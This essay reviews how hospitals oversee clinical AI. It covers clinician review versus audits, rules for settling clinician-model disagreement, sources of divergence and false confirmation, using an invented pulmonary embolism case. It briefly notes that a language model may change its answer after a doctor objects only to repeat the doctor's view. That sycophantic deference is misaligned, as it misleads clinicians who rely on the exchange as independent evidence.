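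These answers are a good reason to let patients refuse AI or ask for a clinician's decision, but weaker evidence for having clinicians check every output. People who value a clinician's review may assume that it works, and might feel differently about one that misses two-thirds of dangerous errors. A hospital could meet much of the demand by telling patients when it uses AI, giving them a clinician they can question, and naming who is responsible if something goes wrong. These measures don't become less important as models improve.

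### Why less case review puts more weight on audits

Wu and colleagues expect health systems to shift clinicians from reviewing every AI output to overseeing and auditing the AI, partly because there will be too many outputs to check. If hospitals do this, errors will reach patients until an audit finds them. In the earlier monitoring example, the model made about 780 additional errors before a hospital that checked 100 cases a month was likely to detect that its error rate had doubled. Reviewers with a 60% catch rate would stop about 470 of those errors, all of which would otherwise affect care.

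Ending case review also frees up time for audits. At one minute per output, reviewing the 10,000 monthly cases in that example takes about 167 hours. If auditing a case takes ten minutes, the hospital could audit 1,000 cases in the same time, ten times as many as before. In about 12 days, it would collect the 390 cases it needs to detect the change. The model would make about 78 additional errors in that time, fewer than the roughly 310 that would get past the reviewers under the old arrangement. If the hospital ended case review without expanding its audits, patients would have less protection than before.

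Auditors would also lose the error reports and override records that reviewers provide. They would have to rely more on random samples, follow-up of patients whom the model did not flag, and separate tests of high-risk groups. They would also have to test how the model performs without a clinician.

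## Whether disagreement between clinician and model is an error to correct

Audits and clinician review exist to find errors, but a clinician and a model can disagree without either of them making one. This is the basis of an objection to both tools:

1. Auditors score a model against a reference standard, and reviewers move its outputs towards their own judgement.
2. Both treat divergence as a sign that someone has erred, and expect correction to remove it.
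3. Some divergence has another source, such as different information about the patient or different views of which harm is worse.
4. Correcting that kind of divergence fixes nothing, and may discard information that would have improved the decision.

The objection's first two steps describe the procedures fairly. An auditor's table has categories for right and wrong answers but none for defensible disagreement. Columbia University's *When clinical judgment and AI predictions point in different directions* announces a talk that similarly argues that people often treat these disagreements as technical failures when they are an inevitable part of working with AI. The objection's strength depends on the third step and on whether anyone can tell defensible disagreement from an ordinary mistake.

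### Three rules for settling a disagreement

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) sorts existing proposals into three rules: the clinician defers to the model, the clinician overrules it, or a second clinician decides.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch give an argument for deferring to models. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read a scan should adopt the opinion of a specialist, who knows more and is more reliable. If a model outperforms the specialist in the same ways, the specialist should adopt the model's answer. They assume that future models will be this good, and they accept that other considerations, such as the patient's values, can override the duty to follow a model. Their main conclusion, however, is that doctors who follow models that nobody can explain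 will find it hard to share information and decisions with patients.

Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, also stop short of defending unconditional deference to a model. They discuss a case in which a dermatologist and a model disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. Pozzi and colleagues quote them as saying that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", because the model has probably learned from several experts. But Grote and Berens argue overall that using such models involves trade-offs.

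The World Health Organization's guidance and the EU's AI Act both call for clinicians to be able to override a model, and Advisory Board (2026) reports that the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians want AI kept in a "supportive role". Patients seem to agree. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, a 2021 survey, 66.8% of 229 patients said the physician's diagnosis should prevail in a disagreement, and 2.6% chose the AI's. These answers show whom patients trusted, but not whether the physician or the AI would have been right.

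Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose the third rule. If a model contradicts the physician's diagnosis, a second physician must give an opinion, but if it agrees, nothing more is required. They argue that when two doctors disagree, each can explain their reasons and one may discover the other's mistake, whereas a diagnostic model cannot take part in such an exchange. Tools that highlight what influenced the model's output still leave the doctor to interpret the highlights, using the same assumptions that a second opinion was supposed to test.

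Kempt and Nagel compare the model to a reliable colleague who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. They think the doctor should not simply adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. They also consider the objection that proven accuracy is enough, as it is for drugs whose workings are poorly understood. They answer that accuracy is a reason to believe the model, but that relying on it only selects one diagnosis over the other and leaves the disagreement unresolved.

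Language models complicate this argument because they can generate reasons and replies to objections. But these reasons are not always reliable, and a model that changes its answer after a doctor objects may only be repeating the doctor's view. An exchange with a model is therefore weaker evidence than one with a colleague.

### A small clot in a patient who has bled before

Pozzi and colleagues test the three rules on an invented case they wrote with clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a blood clot in the lungs (a pulmonary embolism), but it is small and lies in a minor artery.

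Untreated embolisms can kill, and the usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting. But anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding, and some studies suggest that clots this small do not always need treatment. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician. An imaginary program called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians and has been in use for more than five years, recommends a full dose. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The patient is stable and has told Parker about bad experiences with anticoagulants.

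Deferring to PE-TER would discard what Parker learned by seeing and talking to the patient, while overruling it would discard the program's evidence from many similar patients. Parker might do better to use both sources of information and prescribe a short course of the drug. A second opinion would take time, and the second physician might suggest another treatment, such as a drug that dissolves clots.

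Pozzi and colleagues conclude that the three rules share some mistaken assumptions, including that every disagreement needs resolving and that the way to resolve it is to decide who has authority. They define authority strictly, so that an authority's opinion is a reason to stop weighing other evidence. On that definition, neither PE-TER nor Parker should have authority over the treatment, and the program's output is one piece of evidence among several.

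The criticism works well against simple deference but is less fair to the overruling rule. A clinician who may reject an output can usually change it too, so Parker could prescribe the short course under existing guidance. Pozzi and colleagues accept that the rule does not require overruling every time. Their better complaint is that the guidance contains no instructions on when to overrule. Their example of harm from overruling is a 2015 rollercoaster crash in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system. The false overrides in the mammogram study described earlier are closer to medical practice.

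Whether the short course is a good choice depends on evidence about short courses, not on the fact that it lies between the two recommendations. It would still expose the patient to some risk of bleeding, and it might protect less well against another clot.

### Where divergence comes from

The paper's most useful argument is that the right response to a disagreement depends on its source. The table applies a version of this idea to the embolism case.

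| Source of divergence | Example | What an audit can do | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | PE-TER mistakes a blur on the scan for a clot | Measure how often it happens and for whom | Correct the output |
| Different evidence | Only Parker knows how the patient looks and feels | Identify information that the model lacks | Combine both sets of evidence |
| Different weighing of risk | Both know about the past bleeding, but only Parker thinks it makes another bleed likely | Compare predicted risks with what happened to similar patients | Ask what risk each estimate assumes |
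| Different values | Both expect the same risks, but disagree about which harm is worse | Reveal the priorities built into the model | Ask the patient |
| Unsettled expert opinion | Specialists disagree about treating small clots | Report how the experts divided | Explain the options and record the choice |

A disagreement can have several sources at once. Parker has information about the patient that the model lacks, and may also worry more about bleeding. Reviewers can separate the two by giving Parker and the model the same information and checking whether they still disagree.

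When the clinician and the model have different evidence, choosing one answer over the other discards some of it. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one way to combine them, by averaging the probabilities that each gives to every possible diagnosis. But averaging can give the wrong probability even when the two agree. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have an embolism. Each starting from 10%, the clinician raises the probability to 50% after examining the patient, and the model raises it to 50% after analysing the scan. The average is 50%. But if the examination and the scan are independent evidence, each multiplies the odds by nine, and together they raise the probability to 90%. If both had relied on the same scan, 50% would be correct. The clinician therefore needs to know what information the model used as well as its answer.

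### Two correct recommendations

People who accept the same facts can still disagree about values. Suppose that treating 100 patients with small clots prevents three further clots and causes two major bleeds. Whether treatment is the better choice depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

| Badness of a bleed compared with a clot | Clots prevented | Bleeds caused, in clot equivalents | Better choice |
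|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | 2 | Treat |
| One and a half times | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Double | 3 | 4 | Do not treat |

PE-TER might recommend treatment because its developers weighted the harms of clots and bleeding equally, while Parker recommends monitoring because this patient fears a bleed more than a clot. Neither recommendation contains a factual error. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both could be called cautious, since one guards against clots and the other against bleeding.

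An auditor can check the estimates of three harms prevented and two bleeds caused against patients' records, but the records don't show how much a bleed should count. An expert panel that counts the harms equally will recommend treatment for all 100 patients. If 40 of them would count a bleed double, a model that adapted its advice to each patient would match the panel in only 60% of cases. Retraining the model to match the panel would make its advice worse for those 40 patients. The auditor could avoid this by scoring the model's risk estimates separately from its recommendations.

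Real systems have priorities built into them too. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* says that most treatment algorithms aim to maximise life expectancy, although a patient may prefer the treatment that causes the least pain. Instructions can also change a model's priorities. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a researcher who asked GPT-4 about a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. The model recommended hormone treatment when told to take the perspective of a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when told to take a health insurer's.

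This example also shows a limit of the objection. A doctor who disagreed with the second answer would be disagreeing about priorities, but a hospital should still correct a model that puts an insurer's interests ahead of the patient's. Optum's risk score, which predicted cost instead of health needs, had a similar problem. Auditors therefore have to ask whose priorities a model reflects and whether it should reflect them.

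Reviewers have to be careful as well, because a doctor's priorities may differ from the patient's. If Parker rejects the drug out of a personal dread of causing a bleed, overriding PE-TER only replaces one set of values with another, neither of them the patient's. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of the students surveyed agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over an accurate algorithm's when the two disagree about treatment, while only 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose which to follow. The students may have believed that such disagreements are technical, but when a disagreement concerns values, the patient has the better claim to decide.

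### When experts disagree with each other

Experts often disagree about what the evidence means. Pathologists interviewed for *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* distinguished a discrepancy, which is a common difference of professional opinion, from an error, which is a failure to meet an expected standard. They assumed that only errors would create legal liability, but according to the study, courts might distinguish the two differently.

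Auditors can mistake reasonable disagreement for error when they reduce a panel's opinions to a single correct answer. Suppose ten specialists split six to four on each of 100 treatment decisions. If the majority view becomes the reference standard, the specialists will score 60% on average and a model that always picks the majority view will score 100%, even if no specialist made a mistake. Some comparisons that favour AI could be misleading for this reason, particularly comparisons of treatment decisions, which a biopsy cannot settle.

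The problem is worse when the panel is one person. Harvard Magazine describes an experiment in which Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School acted as a "one-person expert panel". Kohane chose which patient to prioritise in 200 pairs of simulated cases, then measured how often three language models made the same choices. This is a reasonable way to compare the models' priorities with one doctor's, but it would be a poor measure of the models' errors because another doctor might have chosen differently.

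An auditor could instead keep the whole range of expert answers and count only outputs outside it as errors. Reviewers could use the same idea. Sand, Durán and Jongsma (2022), in *Responsibility beyond design*, include understanding the range of reasonable outputs among the skills physicians need to work with AI. A doctor who knows the range can reject an output outside it as a probable mistake and consider one inside it as an option.

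Accepting any answer within the range of specialist opinion can also protect bad practice. If four specialists out of ten hold an outdated view, a model that repeats it would pass. Auditors should therefore ask the minority for its reasons, as English courts do under Bolitho. The clinicians in Chen and colleagues' audit agreed little on how harmful some decisions were, but the cause could be vague instructions, careless rating or a real difference of opinion.

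### When both agree and both are wrong

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, agreement between clinician and model settles the matter. Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in their reply, *Agree to disagree*, that the two can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, so agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Pozzi and colleagues borrow the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke and colleagues for cases in which the clinician and the AI agree and are both wrong. The model's answer can then make the clinician more certain of a mistake.

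Clinicians are reassured when a model agrees with them. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians deciding how to treat a patient with low blood pressure were often more confident when the AI's information matched a plan they already had. Cardiologists in *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* said they would rely on a system if it confirmed their judgement. A doctor who trusts the model only when it agrees becomes more confident but never uses it to discover their own mistakes.

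A doctor's added confidence when the model agrees is partly justified. If the clinician and the model in Amoei and colleagues' example gave the same wrong answer in all 15 of their shared errors, they agreed in 860 cases and were wrong in 1.7% of those, compared with 9.5% for the clinician alone. The error rate when they agree would be much higher for diseases that both tend to miss, and agreement would be almost no evidence of a correct diagnosis if both had relied on the same faulty record.

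Jongsma and Sand argue that if disagreements require a second physician, agreements should too. They recognise that this would eliminate the time AI saves, and see it as a possible reason to reject Kempt and Nagel's rule. In the example, second physicians would have to review 860 agreements as well as 140 disagreements to find those last 15 errors. A hospital could instead check a random tenth of the agreements. It would find only one or two of the errors, but over several months it could learn which kinds of case produce them.

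A clinician and a model can also agree on the wrong treatment. PE-TER and Parker might both recommend the anticoagulant because both weigh the two harms equally. If the patient would consider a bleed twice as bad as the other harm, the treatment is wrong for that patient, but because the two recommendations agree, nothing prompts anyone to ask how the patient weighs the harms.

### Patterns no clinician can check

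Sorting disagreements by their source works only if someone can find the source, and Bjerring and Busch explain why that may be impossible. A deep learning network learns from examples by adjusting its settings, often millions of them. Nobody writes the rules it uses, so even experts who can see its inputs and outputs may not know how one led to the other.

Suppose PE-TER recommended treatment because of a pattern in the scan that no doctor had noticed before. Parker would not know whether the pattern was a fluke, a real sign of danger or the result of a built-in preference for preventing clots. *The Deception of Certainty* considers this worst case, in which a model contradicts established methods and nobody can validate its answer. It compares the physician to a novice who has to choose between two experts, but questions how often such cases will occur.

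Ignoring a pattern of disagreement between clinicians and a model can mean losing useful information. Pierson and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported. It explained more of Black patients' additional pain than radiologists' usual grades did. An auditor who used those grades as the reference standard would have counted some of the model's most valuable information as error.

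But this example also shows that people can test a pattern they cannot explain, as the researchers did by comparing the model's output with what patients said about their pain. Hospitals can similarly collect the cases in which clinician and model disagreed and find out later who was right. In Amoei and colleagues' example, the model was right in 92.5% of all cases but in only 80 of the 140 disagreements that had one correct answer, or 57%. The second figure is more relevant to a doctor who has just disagreed with the model, and it gives only a weak reason to defer.

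Auditors can also look for hidden priorities by changing the inputs. Suppose treatment would prevent three clots per 100 patients, and an auditor gradually raises the expected number of bleeds. If PE-TER stops recommending treatment when the number passes three, it weights the two harms equally. If it stops at 1.5, it weights a bleed twice as heavily as a clot. The test works only if the auditor can vary the risk of bleeding without changing anything else that affects the recommendation.

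These tests describe how a model behaves across many cases, so Parker cannot learn from them why it recommended the drug for this patient. The stronger objection is therefore right that some disagreements will stay unexplained, but the hospital can still know how often to trust the model in such disagreements and what priorities it tends to follow.

### Whether governing requires agreement

One reply to the objection is that later evidence will show who was right, which is often true of a diagnosis. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* begins with a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a serious heart condition or a less urgent gut problem. Further tests can usually tell these apart, and the hospital can then record an error.

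Outcomes are less helpful for judging treatment decisions. In the anticoagulant example, the drug prevents three clots and causes two bleeds per 100 patients, so at least 95 of the 100 would have the same result with or without it. If Parker's patient recovers without treatment, that is very weak evidence that monitoring was the better choice. A large trial could measure the risks. If five in 100 untreated patients had another clot and two in 100 treated patients did, researchers would need nearly 600 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a perfect trial could not determine how much a bleed should count relative to a clot.

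A second reply is that many divergences are plain errors. When a scribe records a physical examination during a telephone call, or a fracture detector misses a displaced hip fracture, the disagreement does not reflect different values. The objection has little force for tools like these, but it matters much more for advice about treatment, further tests and when to send a patient home. Pozzi and colleagues make their case with one invented patient and do not estimate how often real disagreements are free of error. Hospitals should therefore look for an error first, especially since a vendor could excuse a faulty product by calling its mistakes a different perspective.

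A system can arguably be governable even when the clinician and the model disagree, if people can later trace and challenge the decision. If Parker records PE-TER's advice, the patient's fear of bleeding and the reason for monitoring, a colleague can question the decision without assuming that either one made a mistake.

Such records are becoming more important in England. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol reporting that the body handling negligence claims for the health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an output, and to give a better reason than "the system produced it". The review adds that these notes would make disagreements visible to the people monitoring the system. The notes would be more informative than an override rate alone if doctors also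 recorded the source of each disagreement, although busy doctors may pick the quickest option on the form.

Developers can help by showing what a recommendation leaves out. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, suggest that systems display their uncertainty and warn clinicians when information about the patient's experience is missing. PE-TER could show the expected numbers of clots and bleeds, and state that it has no information on which the patient fears more. Starke and colleagues warn that too much caution can also mislead when the evidence is very strong.

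### The cost of having no standard protocol

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should cover every kind of disagreement, because the sources vary too much. But Parker still has to decide what to do for a breathless patient. They list many options, including reconsidering the diagnosis, repeating a test, gathering more evidence, adjusting the dose and referring the patient to another specialist, but do not say which to try first. They also reject second opinions partly because of the delay to treatment, though several of their own suggestions would delay it too.

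In the Shared CAIRE project, clinicians and actors playing patients both worried about what happens when an AI tool and a clinician disagree. Without a rule for such cases, doctors under pressure are likely to fall back on habit or do whatever seems safest legally. Two patients with the same clot and the same wishes could then receive different treatment depending on who was on duty.

Berz takes the opposite view to Pozzi and colleagues and calls for a structured procedure, with the method chosen to suit the clinical setting. Berz also warns against asking patients to decide between a doctor and a model when they cannot assess either. Clinicians can still ask patients about their values, because a patient who cannot judge a scan can say whether another bleed would be worse than another clot.

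Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, proposes a compulsory step called dialectical review. The physician sees the patient's original data alongside the model's output and must assess the output critically before endorsing or overriding it. The software should also require the physician to justify both agreement and disagreement, which could reduce false confirmation. The proposal is untested and would add work for every output. Aiersilan also proposes treating the physician and the AI as a single responsible unit, but software cannot be held accountable by a patient or a court, so the hospital would still have to name a responsible person.

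Pozzi and colleagues' argument rules out one fixed answer to every disagreement, but it leaves room for a fixed order of questions. For a treatment decision, a hospital could tell clinicians to:

1. Check for a plain error, such as the wrong patient's scan or an old test result.
2. Ask what each side knew that the other did not.
3. If the choice depends on which harm is worse, ask the patient.
4. If the disagreement remains, get a second opinion when there is time. Otherwise the responsible clinician decides, records the reason and sets a time to reconsider.

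In an emergency there may be time only for the first check, and the patient may be unconscious. For common emergencies, the hospital could agree beforehand on a default treatment, preferably one that staff can stop or reverse, and let clinicians depart from it if they state a reason. The default would be wrong for some patients, but auditors could find out how often, which is much harder if every clinician improvises.
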